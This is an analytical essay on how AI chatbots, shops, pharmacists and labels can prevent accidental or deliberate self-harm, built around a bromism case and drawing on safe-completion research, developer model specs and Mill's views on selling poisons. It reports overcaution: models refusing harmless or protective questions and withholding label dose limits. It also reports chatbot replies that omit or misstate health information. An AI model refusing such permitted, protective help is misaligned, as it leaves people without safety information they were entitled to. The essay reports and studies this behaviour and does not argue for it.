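# Preventing self-harm between AI advice and action: what models, shops and pharmacists should each do

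## The steps from a question to an injury

Non-malicious self-harm is injury to oneself, by mistake, by knowingly taking a risk or on purpose, with no wish to hurt anyone else. It happened long before AI chatbots existed, and shops, pharmacists, product labels and poison lines were already helping to prevent it. Chatbots have added a new way for it to start. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, cites a report by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. Some of those people act on what they read, and a few come to harm. Several parties could step in between the question and the injury. Each knows something different, and how much each should do is unsettled.

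### The bromism case

In August 2025 three doctors published the case of a 60-year-old man in Seattle who had been reading about how table salt (sodium chloride) harms health. He found only advice on eating less sodium, with nothing on avoiding chloride. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, he consulted ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online and ate it in place of salt for three months. Bromide is similar enough to chloride to take its place in the body, where it builds up and disrupts nerve cells. The resulting illness, bromism, can include psychosis. The man came to an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. The hospital held him involuntarily and treated him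 with fluids and an antipsychotic. He went home after three weeks and was still well two weeks later.

The illness is well documented. A blood test found bromide far above the normal range, and the man's symptoms subsided once he stopped taking it and got treatment. The only evidence that he took it for three months and bought it online is his own account, given while he was recovering. His doctors never saw the ChatGPT log and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what it had told him. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line as typical of such harms, because no record exists outside the company's own systems.

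The doctors had the man's recollection of reading that chloride can be swapped with bromide. To this they added "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", in a passage that 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reproduces. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The test shows that such an answer was possible, but not that the man received one. The doctors suspected that he had misread a reply to a question that did not look medical, though Popular Science's *Man develops psychosis following ChatGPT's salt-free diet* reports that they cautioned this was speculation.

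Later retellings go beyond the evidence. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, from August 2026, states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap, and says the doctors asked it how to remove chloride from the diet. The doctors' own quoted words do not mention diet. The difference matters because bromide is a reasonable answer to a chemistry question about cleaning but a dangerous one to a question about food. No one can say that the man would have stayed well without ChatGPT, either. Other recent patients got bromism from supplements they had bought online, with no chatbot involved, and Dolan (2025) points out in *His psychosis was a mystery* that a single case cannot establish causation or show how common such events are.

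### Seven steps, and who could see what

Even with those gaps, the case is useful because its stages are easy to separate: a question, an answer, a decision, a purchase, possession of the product, its use, and a rescue.

When the man typed his question, he was probably the only person who knew of his plan. A doctor, a dietitian or a friend might have talked him out of it if they had known. Privacy is part of a chatbot's appeal. In a national survey that DeVerna and colleagues cite, 36% of the American adults who used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they were more comfortable looking things up privately. A question about a salt substitute probably also seemed harmless. The people surveyed in *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis* asked ChatGPT mostly about beauty products, vitamins and dietary supplements, and much less about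 birth control or medicines for giving up smoking. The researchers think this means people rely on the chatbot where the stakes seem low.

OpenAI was the next party with a chance to act, when its model answered the question. It had the text of the question and had decided in advance, through training and instructions, how its model would treat questions of that kind. It did not know the man's purpose unless he stated it or the model asked. His doctors presumed that a medical professional would have asked, and thought it "highly unlikely" that an expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a replacement for salt. Newer models seem less likely to make this mistake, though the evidence here is one writer's trial. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026. None of them repeated the mistake,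 but he found that the answers to his health questions left things out.

A better answer from a chatbot does not guarantee a better decision by the user. In a trial described in the *eClinicalMedicine* editorial, chatbots working alone reached the right diagnosis in 95% of medical scenarios, but members of the public who used chatbots on the same scenarios identified the condition in only 35%. Much of that gap must come from what people type and what they take from the reply, which no developer fully controls. OpenAI emphasized this step in its response to the Seattle case. A spokesperson pointed Live Science to terms under which users should not treat the output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. Only the man could act on that when he decided what to do, and his background in nutrition may have made him overconfident.

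The seller was the first party outside the conversation who could have stopped him. A seller knows the product, the quantity and the address, but cannot tell from a single order that the buyer means to eat something other customers order for cleaning or industrial work. It can still know the general danger of bromide. American regulators took several forms of bromide out of over-the-counter medicines in the 1970s and 1980s, and bromism became rare afterwards. A shop could therefore put a notice on the product page, or ask a question at the checkout, without knowing anything about the customer.

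Once the packet arrived, the remaining safeguards were its label and anyone else in the house. The published accounts do not record what warnings the packet carried. Labels can fail. *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) mentions bromide poisoning from a bathing salt that people swallowed despite its label.

The man's use continued for three months, long enough for somebody to notice. He later said he had had acne, poor sleep, fatigue, unsteady muscles and constant thirst. A family doctor or pharmacist who heard that list might have asked what had changed in his diet. When a single act causes the harm, however, the injury follows almost immediately, so prevention has to come before the act.

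Emergency doctors and Poison Control, the American advice service for poisonings, rescued the man. He denied taking any medicines or supplements, which may have been true from his point of view, since he had only changed his salt. Bromide also interferes with the standard test for chloride, so the first results were misleading. *Live Science* and *Popular Science* both report that the doctors worked out the diagnosis from his unusual blood chemistry and heard about ChatGPT only afterwards. In the *Psychiatric Times* account, however, the blood results made sense only once the exposure was known. The psychiatrist who wrote that account had once treated a man whose bromism came from a stomach remedy, and solved the case by asking the man's wife about his belching, which prompted her to take the bottle out of her handbag. In the Seattle case, the closest equivalent evidence was a chat log that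 the doctors could not get. DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right of access to their own health conversations, partly so that patients can show clinicians what they read.

The AI company had the question and the seller knew about the purchase, but neither had the other's information. The hospital initially had no information about either.

### Mistake, knowing risk and deliberate self-harm

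The Seattle man wanted to be healthier and did not know that what he was eating would poison him. Such mistakes can be dangerous even when no poison is involved. In a report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, described an AI system that advised a patient to try an antiparasitic drug for testicular cancer. Wachter thought the drug itself would probably do no damage. The danger was that the patient would go without treatment for a treatable cancer, and a shop that declined to sell the drug would not have changed that.

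Other people know the danger and go ahead. In November 2023 a user named Sam asked ChatGPT how much of a widely sold herbal painkiller to take for a strong high, and said he wanted to avoid an overdose. According to logs his mother gave the news site SFGATE, the model replied that it could not advise on using substances and told him to see a health professional. Eleven seconds later he wrote that in that case he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and closed the tab.

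Deliberate self-harm is injury that the person intends. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. Tuquero (2025) reports, from transcripts the family supplied, that by the following March he was telling it that it was his only friend. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT contributed to his death by suicide, and OpenAI denies responsibility. (In the United States, anyone with suicidal thoughts can reach a trained counsellor by calling 988.) Cases like this follow the seven steps less closely. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an April 2026 article on chatbots and mental health, describes a minority of users who drift towards a crisis over days or weeks, with risk that rarely appears at a single tipping point. There may be no single question that a model should have caught, and the person may not have bought anything.

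These differences affect which safeguards could work. A warning informs people of a danger but leaves the choice to them. It might well have been enough for the man in Seattle, who had every reason to heed it. It would have helped Sam less, because he already knew that he could overdose and was asking how to avoid it. A warning also gives no reason to stop to someone who intends to cause an injury.

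When a model refuses a request, it keeps a dangerous detail from a person in crisis, at least in that conversation. Refusal left Sam with the same plan and no more information than before, and it is hard to know whether a fuller answer would have made him safer. If ChatGPT had refused the man in Seattle, he might have asked a dietitian, or he might have found the same chemistry on a web page.

Friction is added time, effort or questioning that slows an action without forbidding it, such as a waiting period or a pharmacist's question at the counter. It works without anyone having to guess the person's intention, because a delay gives a mistaken buyer time to learn of the mistake and a desperate one time for the crisis to pass. A person who has already weighed the risk will mostly find it a nuisance.

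Most of the difficulty is that models and shopkeepers usually can't tell whether they are dealing with a chemistry student, a dieter or a person in despair, because all three can use the same words. Someone who is only curious at first may also be in a different state of mind a month later.

### How this differs from malicious misuse

Much work on AI safety is about a different sort of user. Alex Stamos teaches a Stanford course on the subject, and his lecture slides, *AI Safety Part I*, sort the field into four kinds of problem. For misuse, the key question is how people are "weaponizing" the technology, and for accidents it is whether the system works correctly. The bromism case doesn't fit either category well, because nobody weaponised the system and, if the doctors' guess is right, it may have given a passable answer to the question it received.

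In malicious misuse, the person asking hurts someone else without their consent. The asker expects resistance and will lie or rephrase to get past it, so a safeguard has to work against someone trying to defeat it. When it blocks the request, only the asker loses, and they had no claim to the help.

Here the person asking is also the person who gets hurt. An adult may consent to the risk, as adults do with alcohol and mountaineering, and stopping him then needs more justification than stopping a poisoner. He is often not trying to defeat the safeguard. The man in Seattle would presumably have welcomed a warning, and Sam explained unprompted why he was asking. People who intend to hurt themselves may well hide it, so they are more open than poisoners only by degree, but a system that treats everyone who asks as an opponent will misjudge many of them. A wrong refusal also harms the person it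 is meant to protect.

Another difference is an advantage, because someone about to poison himself by mistake must first get hold of the product. On the way he often passes a gatekeeper, a person or organisation able to stop or question a step towards harm, such as a retailer or pharmacist. Discussions of AI health advice tend to leave out shops and pharmacists. DeVerna and colleagues list AI companies, social media and search platforms, users and policymakers as being in a position to act, but not shops or pharmacists. Yet in the Seattle case, a shop had the last clear chance to act before the man had the bromide at home.

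Researchers have also argued more generally about where safeguards belong. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, separates hazards, which are chances of future harm, from harms that occur, and warns that reducing the hazard in each component may not reduce the harm. Its example is Hurricane Katrina. After the levees broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay is sceptical of policies that concentrate on the AI model. It also criticises developers who rely on their terms of service, pointing out that carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even where the contract forbids it. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to two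 critics of model-level safeguards, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

For non-malicious self-harm, O'Keefe's position looks like the right place to start. Changing a model's answers affects every user at once, including the great majority who were never in danger. A check at the till affects only people who buy the product, and doesn't help a patient whose mistake is to stay away from a doctor. O'Keefe's position leaves open the hard question of how to divide the work between AI developers and the older gatekeepers, and whether the legal duty should follow the same division. The answer depends first on what a model can do with a question like the one from Seattle, without information about who is asking or what happens next.

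## What a model can do when asked: refuse, answer in part or redirect

Suppose someone types "My painkiller isn't working. Can I take more?" into a chatbot. The same message could come from a person with toothache who hasn't read the packet, a regular user who wants a stronger effect, or someone thinking about suicide. Most senders are probably in pain and would follow the label if somebody told them what was on it. A model has four broad ways to reply.

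### Four replies to one question

A full answer treats the message as an ordinary request for information. The model gives the limit on the label and the time to leave between doses, then answers any follow-up questions, including those about going over the limit. That suits the person with toothache. A person in crisis gets the same facts, and for them the danger is mostly in the answers about exceeding the limit.

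A model refuses when it decides not to give what the person asked for. The simplest refusal is a one-sentence apology. It withholds any detail that could hurt someone, but also the dose limit printed on the packet, which is the fact most likely to protect a person about to take too much by mistake.

A safe completion is an answer that helps as far as it safely can and leaves out the dangerous detail. Here the model could tell the person to stay within the label's limit, mention that other products in the cupboard may contain the same ingredient, and ask how much they have taken today. It would not discuss what larger amounts do, and someone with toothache loses almost nothing without that information.

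Redirection sends the person to somebody better placed to help, such as a pharmacist, a poison line or, if the message contains signs of despair, a crisis line. A model can redirect instead of answering or as well as answering. A pharmacist can look at the person's other medicines, which the model can't, but only if the person goes. When ChatGPT told Sam in 2023 to see a health professional, he closed the tab. A person with toothache who is given a suicide helpline number will probably conclude that the chatbot is no use for questions about medicines.

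When a model can't tell whether a sender is at risk of self-harm, it may give a full answer to someone who is or a bare refusal to someone who isn't. A safe completion is attractive in such cases because it is an attempt to write one reply that is acceptable either way.

### Training a model to answer in part

OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that a change of tone could decide whether such a model answered. They asked o3, an OpenAI model with the older training, two questions about setting off fireworks material from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but one used neutral engineering language and the other sounded slightly more suspicious. The model answered the neutral one in full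 and refused the other outright.

Yuan and colleagues propose a two-stage method. In the first stage, they make example answers for the model to copy. They attach OpenAI's written policy on a topic to a user's prompt and have a reasoning model consult the policy before it answers. Another model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer, but leaves out the policy so that the model learns to apply it without seeing it. An earlier version told the model either to comply or to refuse, while the new one lets it choose between a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and some alternatives.

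The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward *r* is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Invented scores for the painkiller question show the effect. A reply that explains in detail what a large excess would do might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.09. A bare apology might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives 0.10. A reply that states the label's limit, cautions about other products and suggests ringing a pharmacist might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives 0.70. Under the older training, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, so an apology could get full marks whenever refusal was the right choice.

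The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, meaning how well a reply supports the user's "underlying well-being and goals" when the model can't do what the user asked. A model can therefore receive a good reward for a considerate refusal that offers useful alternatives, but not for a curt one.

Under OpenAI's old policy on illegal activity, a model refused if the prompt looked too much like a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the model's response would make a harmful act materially easier. But if the user plainly states a wish to do harm, the model should still decline to give even general information that it would give anybody else.

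Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, collecting four answers to each prompt from every model. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The model with safe-completion training was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe as the other on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

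The new training also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

An AI model did most of the grading, and its rubric gave a bare refusal the lowest possible mark for helpfulness, so some of the gain in helpfulness follows from how it was defined. But human reviewers came to a similar view without seeing OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they judged 90% of the experimental safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the counterpart's in 30%. The comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3 is weaker evidence, because GPT-5 Thinking was also newer and more capable in other ways.

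These results are encouraging, but they apply only partly to non-malicious self-harm. Yuan and colleagues report results for illegal activity, erotic content, hate and private information, which don't directly measure replies to people at risk of suicide. The method may also do little to prevent harm from honest mistakes. If the man in Seattle asked what can replace chloride and a model listed bromide among the options, the reply probably broke no safety policy and would have scored well on both safety and helpfulness. Safe completion removes detail that a model identifies as dangerous, but here the danger came from a use that the question may never have mentioned.

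OpenAI has since retired both production models from ChatGPT, GPT-5 Thinking in February 2026 and o3 in August, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Safe completion remained after they were retired, because OpenAI had made it the standard style of refusal in its written rules in September 2025. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), other researchers try to steer a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives while keeping its existing boundary between what it will and won't answer.

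### What developers tell their models to do

Training still requires a policy for how the model should behave. OpenAI publishes a general one, the *Model Spec*, and revises it every few months. The October 2025 edition gives each rule a level of authority. Neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override the strictest rules, called "root" rules.

OpenAI's ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule. It applies even when the user hasn't mentioned suicide, if the context strongly suggests a credible risk. In OpenAI's example, a user says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy rope. OpenAI wants the model to express concern and point the user to support. A reply that sympathises about the job and then says where to buy rope is marked as a violation.

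Some people who send that message will be moving out of a flat and need rope to tie furniture to a van. They will find the reply odd, and perhaps intrusive. But they lose very little, because they can find rope without a chatbot's help, while a sympathetic reply might matter a great deal to someone in despair. This reasoning is weaker for medicines, because the information a cautious model leaves out may protect people from harm.

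OpenAI has a weaker rule for medical questions. Its models should inform people without giving definitive advice, which should come from a licensed professional, and should add a short disclaimer. For a user who gets dizzy on standing up, OpenAI approves of a reply that explains the usual cause, suggests standing up slowly and says when to see a doctor, but rejects a one-line diagnosis. A business can override this rule, so an app for hospital staff could give firmer advice than ChatGPT gives the public.

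The examples don't always call for the same response. A user on a video call who has never used a chainsaw should get a recommendation to seek professional guidance. When another user asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly, OpenAI classes almost the same recommendation as a violation, because the model "refuses to be helpful". Chainsaws are more dangerous than kitchen knives, which explains the difference well enough, but a model still has to determine where a question about tablets falls between the two.

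For requests that might involve wrongdoing, OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when the purpose is unclear. It also tells them never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, though pharmacists ask similar questions every day. A model can still ask how many tablets a person has already taken, because the purpose is to give better help. If models apply the rule too broadly, they could miss their best chance of catching a mistake.

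OpenAI has changed its Model Spec several times since. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which put teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals" (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). In August 2026, according to its release notes, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help with a question like the Seattle man's, if he revealed his belief that he ought to replace the chloride in his diet.

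The largest revision came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a structure built around five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The structure is meant to let models use judgement where no instruction fits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that a new passage covers how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red-line principles unchanged and the document as a whole similar in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases.

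In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says a model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but should leave the choice to the user and not act on its own guess about where that reflection will lead. For an adult with a risky but legal plan, this suggests that the model should warn them frankly and then respect their choice. The passage gives less guidance about a person whose judgement a crisis has temporarily changed.

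Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict procedures. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, they think Claude might come to care more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. They worry that this attitude would spread to other conversations.

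When a request could lead to harm, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh several considerations. One is how much difference Claude's help would make if the information is freely available anyway. Consent counts in favour of answering when only the asker is at risk, while vulnerability counts against it. Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the reply that works best across all of them.

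For the painkiller question, that exercise leads to much the same reply as safe completion. Nearly all of the 1,000 senders would benefit from knowing the limit on the label, and very few could do harm with it. If the message also said that nobody would miss the sender, the 1,000 people who might write it would be a different group at greater risk, and the best reply would change. But the exercise depends on guessing well who those people are, and Askell and Carlsmith don't give Claude figures.

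Anthropic also tells Claude that it need not behave as "the last line of defense". This is reasonable when a pharmacist or shop could intervene before the answer leads to injury, but riskier when nobody else could.

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably agree about most ordinary questions. A fixed rule is easier for outsiders to check and harder for a user to argue with, which matters when someone at risk has a plausible story. Judgement works better for people whose situations nobody foresaw when writing the rule. A firm rule seems right for suicide, where a wrong answer can't be undone and a protective reply usually does little harm, but it would often block useful safety information about medicines and drugs.

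Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, reports significant gaps. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training may lag behind a new rule, can never cover every situation, and can teach a model to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then fail in new settings. In OpenAI's own tests, newer models follow the rules better, although a small part of that improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release.

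### How chatbots have done in tests

In August 2025 McBain and colleagues, a team led from the research organisation RAND, published the best-known early test, which examined how ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini respond to questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels, according to how likely a direct answer was to help someone hurt themselves. The researchers then put each question to each chatbot 100 times, producing 9,000 replies, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly.

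ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics, and never directly answered the very high-risk ones, as the clinicians would have wanted. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate risk levels. Claude was more likely than ChatGPT to answer directly, and Gemini was much less likely than either, even when asked harmless questions about statistics.

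The study is a limited guide to real conversations. The researchers asked each question on its own, with no history and no user in distress, and counted direct answers without rating how well a chatbot declined or what support it offered. The models they tested are also more than a year old. But the weakness on medium-risk questions is important, because people in trouble often ask questions that are neither plainly academic nor plainly dangerous.

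Two months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards support. Measuring against its own standard, OpenAI said that responses falling short of its desired behaviour dropped by 65–80% after an update on 3 October. This is a relative reduction, so if 10 in every 100 replies had been poor, between 2 and 3.5 would still be poor. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small percentage is a lot of people.

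As part of the October change, OpenAI switched which model replied to the sensitive parts of conversations. It had been sending them to its slower reasoning models. According to its release notes, the updated GPT-5 Instant handled them just as well, so the company began routing them there for a quicker reply. It has since replaced that model several times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August release that gave free users another new default model. Any published test of a chatbot therefore covers a product that people may soon stop using, and researchers have to repeat their tests to find out whether a safeguard still works.

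In October 2026, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families, gave its independent judgement on ChatGPT for Teens, the version that OpenAI offers to younger users. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's figure for 2025, because poor replies to distress can become much rarer while a product for teenagers remains unsafe overall. But the judgement came ten months after OpenAI published its principles for teenagers, and it is a reason not to assume that those principles describe what teenagers get.

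Long conversations are harder to test than single questions and probably more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. A single question tests whether a model recognises an alarming sentence, but a user may never write one in a conversation that lasts for weeks. The model also bases its later replies partly on its earlier ones.

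When people ask chatbots about drugs, the problem is often a wrong answer. In 2025 Wang and colleagues published HRIPBench, a set of 2,160 questions that people who use drugs might ask to reduce their risk, each with an answer and supporting evidence. The questions covered safety limits, quantities, and the risks of combining substances. Leading models of the time struggled to answer accurately, and some of their mistakes could have put people in serious danger. In Illingworth's October 2026 trial, chatbots avoided the bromide mistake but left things out of their health answers, which suggests that omission remains a problem even where outright errors have become rarer.

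### What refusing costs

These errors would be a good reason to refuse all questions about drugs if people who got no answer gave up their plans, but Sam, for one, seems to have meant to go ahead anyway. For someone like him, the realistic alternatives to a chatbot's answer are a forum, a friend or a guess. Some forums give careful advice, but a guess is likely to be worse than a cautious and accurate reply.

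Over-refusal means refusing a request that would have been harmless or protective to answer. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest to measure this, using 250 safe questions that look dangerous. One is how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the questions outright, evidently because it had learned to react to alarming words. Developers have since worked on the problem, and a current model would be very unlikely to refuse the Python question.

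Health questions are a harder case because their alarming words often do describe a danger. A parent whose child has swallowed something, a nurse checking a prescription and a person planning to hurt themselves may all ask what amount is dangerous. A refusal delays the nurse by a minute, but it could endanger the child unless it includes the number of a poison line, so redirection matters even when a model gives no other help. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec includes a commitment for ChatGPT that people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", which a blanket refusal to discuss medicines would break.

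Safe completion reduces this problem without eliminating it. In biology tests by Yuan and colleagues, which deliberately included harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, the experimental safe-completion model was as safe as its refusal-trained counterpart and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on the four-point scale. A biology student usually wants general principles, and so loses little when the model leaves out operational detail. But harm reduction, which means helping people who will use drugs anyway to do so with less danger, often depends on the specifics that a cautious policy removes. A model that tells these people only that drugs are risky leaves out information they could have acted on.

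Some of the remaining advice is useful to nearly everybody. A model can urge a person not to use drugs alone, describe the signs that call for an ambulance, and explain that they may have lost the tolerance they once had. None of this helps someone hurt themselves, and it keeps the person in the conversation, where they may say something that changes how the model should respond. The hard disagreement is over whether to give amounts, because an accurate figure can stop an accidental overdose but could also guide a deliberate one, and no wording can restrict it to the people it would protect.

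Refusing can also do harm in mental health conversations, because a person who has just told somebody about suicidal thoughts for the first time could easily take an abrupt refusal as a rejection. In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI tells models never to change the subject or quit when a user talks about suicidal thoughts. It counts it as a violation if a model replies that it isn't comfortable discussing the topic. A model can decline to give information about methods and keep listening.

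### What a model can learn about the person asking

A chatbot has one advantage over a shop assistant because people tell it about their lives. Over several weeks, a user may mention a lost job, then poor sleep, then a feeling of being a burden. Each message may not be alarming by itself, but together they might worry any friend who read them. OpenAI's October 2026 guidance on context and memory could help a model connect these messages.

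A model may not have access to everything a user has told it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI shortens it, giving priority to the newest messages, and the user may not know which parts are gone. A remark about suicide in the first week could be missing when the same person asks about medicines in the fourth, unless the model has stored it elsewhere. People can also leave the earlier record behind by opening a new chat, switching off memory or using a different company's chatbot.

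A model can't check a user's age itself, so age has to be inferred. In December 2025 OpenAI began introducing a system that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage safeguards and lets adults prove their age. This is the better default, because mistaking an adult for a teenager causes inconvenience, whereas the opposite mistake may leave a teenager without protection. Some teenagers will still be misclassified as adults.

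Prescriptions are even harder to verify. A user can say that a doctor prescribed a medicine, or upload a photograph of the label, but an ordinary chatbot has no access to pharmacy records. It can't confirm that the prescription is real or current, or check what else the person takes. It also usually doesn't know what the person has bought, how much they already have at home, or whether they went ahead after the conversation ended. OpenAI says that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

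A model can ask what the user plans to do. Someone about to make an honest mistake has no reason to lie, although people who want to hide something will. If the man in Seattle had told ChatGPT that he planned to eat the bromide, a competent model would have had enough information to warn him.

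## Warnings, in an answer and on a label

If ChatGPT had warned the man in Seattle, he could still have ordered the sodium bromide and eaten it. Refusals and limits on sales keep information or products from people who have good reasons for wanting them, whereas a warning takes those people only a few seconds to read. Warnings are therefore easy to defend, but anyone can ignore them.

### Mill on the sale of poisons

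The classic argument for warning people rather than stopping them is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). In chapter V, Mill asks how far a government may restrict the sale of poisons. He starts from the principle that people answer to society for harming others, but not for conduct that concerns only themselves. Others may advise them, persuade them or avoid them over such conduct, but may not punish them. Mill treats restricting the sale of poisons as a question of liberty, rather than an ordinary regulation of trade, because it makes a product harder for buyers to get.

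A government might interfere with the sale of poisons to prevent crimes or accidents. Mill thinks a ban would be right if people used poisons only for murder. But people also buy them for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects these buyers too. He is wary of preventive powers in general, because almost anything people are free to do could make some crime easier.

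Mill's example of preventing an accident is a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. A bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky, nobody but the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others should warn him and let him decide. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents them from thinking properly.

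He applies this reasoning to three policies. A government may make sellers label a poison as dangerous, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. It should not demand a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make honest purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. But it may require the seller to record the time, the buyer's name and address, exactly what they bought, and the purpose they gave. Where there is no prescription, it may also require a witness. These rules create evidence against poisoners without causing honest buyers much trouble.

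The register deters people who are afraid of being caught, so it does little to prevent self-harm, where the buyer and the victim are the same person. Asking why the buyer wants the substance is more useful. Mill wanted the answer recorded in case of a later crime. But if a seller had asked the man in Seattle why he wanted sodium bromide, he might have said it was for his food.

Mill's claim about labels also needs a qualification, because while most buyers have good reason to want to know that a product is poisonous, a person in crisis may be looking for that information in order to use it. This affects how manufacturers should word a warning more than whether they should print one. They can state that a product is dangerous to swallow, and whom to call if someone has swallowed it, without describing how much harm a given amount would do.

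### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two forms. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are uninformed or not truly voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides the choice of a competent adult who understands the risk. For example, it is soft paternalism to pull a man back from a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, but hard paternalism if he has read the warning notice and still wants to cross.

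Feinberg rejected hard paternalism but accepted the soft form, because a choice that someone makes in ignorance is not fully their own. He also thought that choices can be more or less voluntary, and that the standard for counting a choice as voluntary should be higher when the possible harm is grave or irreversible. On this view, a shop has more reason to check that a customer understands a product when it is a poison than when it is a very hot chilli sauce. A warning hardly counts as paternalism, since the person can disregard it.

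Mill and Feinberg agree that a mistaken buyer, such as the man in Seattle, should be warned. Holding back his parcel long enough to explain the danger would have been equivalent to stopping him at the bridge.

Mill thinks adults who know the risk should be warned and then left alone. He adds that if people may do something, others may advise them to do it, though he is unsure about advisers who make money by promoting a harmful activity. That would allow a chatbot to talk frankly with an adult about a risky but legal plan. Sam is a harder case because he was only partly informed. A warning specific enough to tell him something new might have included the detail that a safe completion leaves out. Mill didn't face this problem because the warning he had in mind was a single word on a label, marking the drug as dangerous.

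Mill's rule against forcible prevention does not protect a child's choice. If a 13-year-old reads a warning and carries on, adults should not feel bound to respect that decision, and a parent, a seller or an AI developer may need to do more than warn. A manufacturer does not know who will read the packet, whereas OpenAI at least tries to estimate whether a user is under 18.

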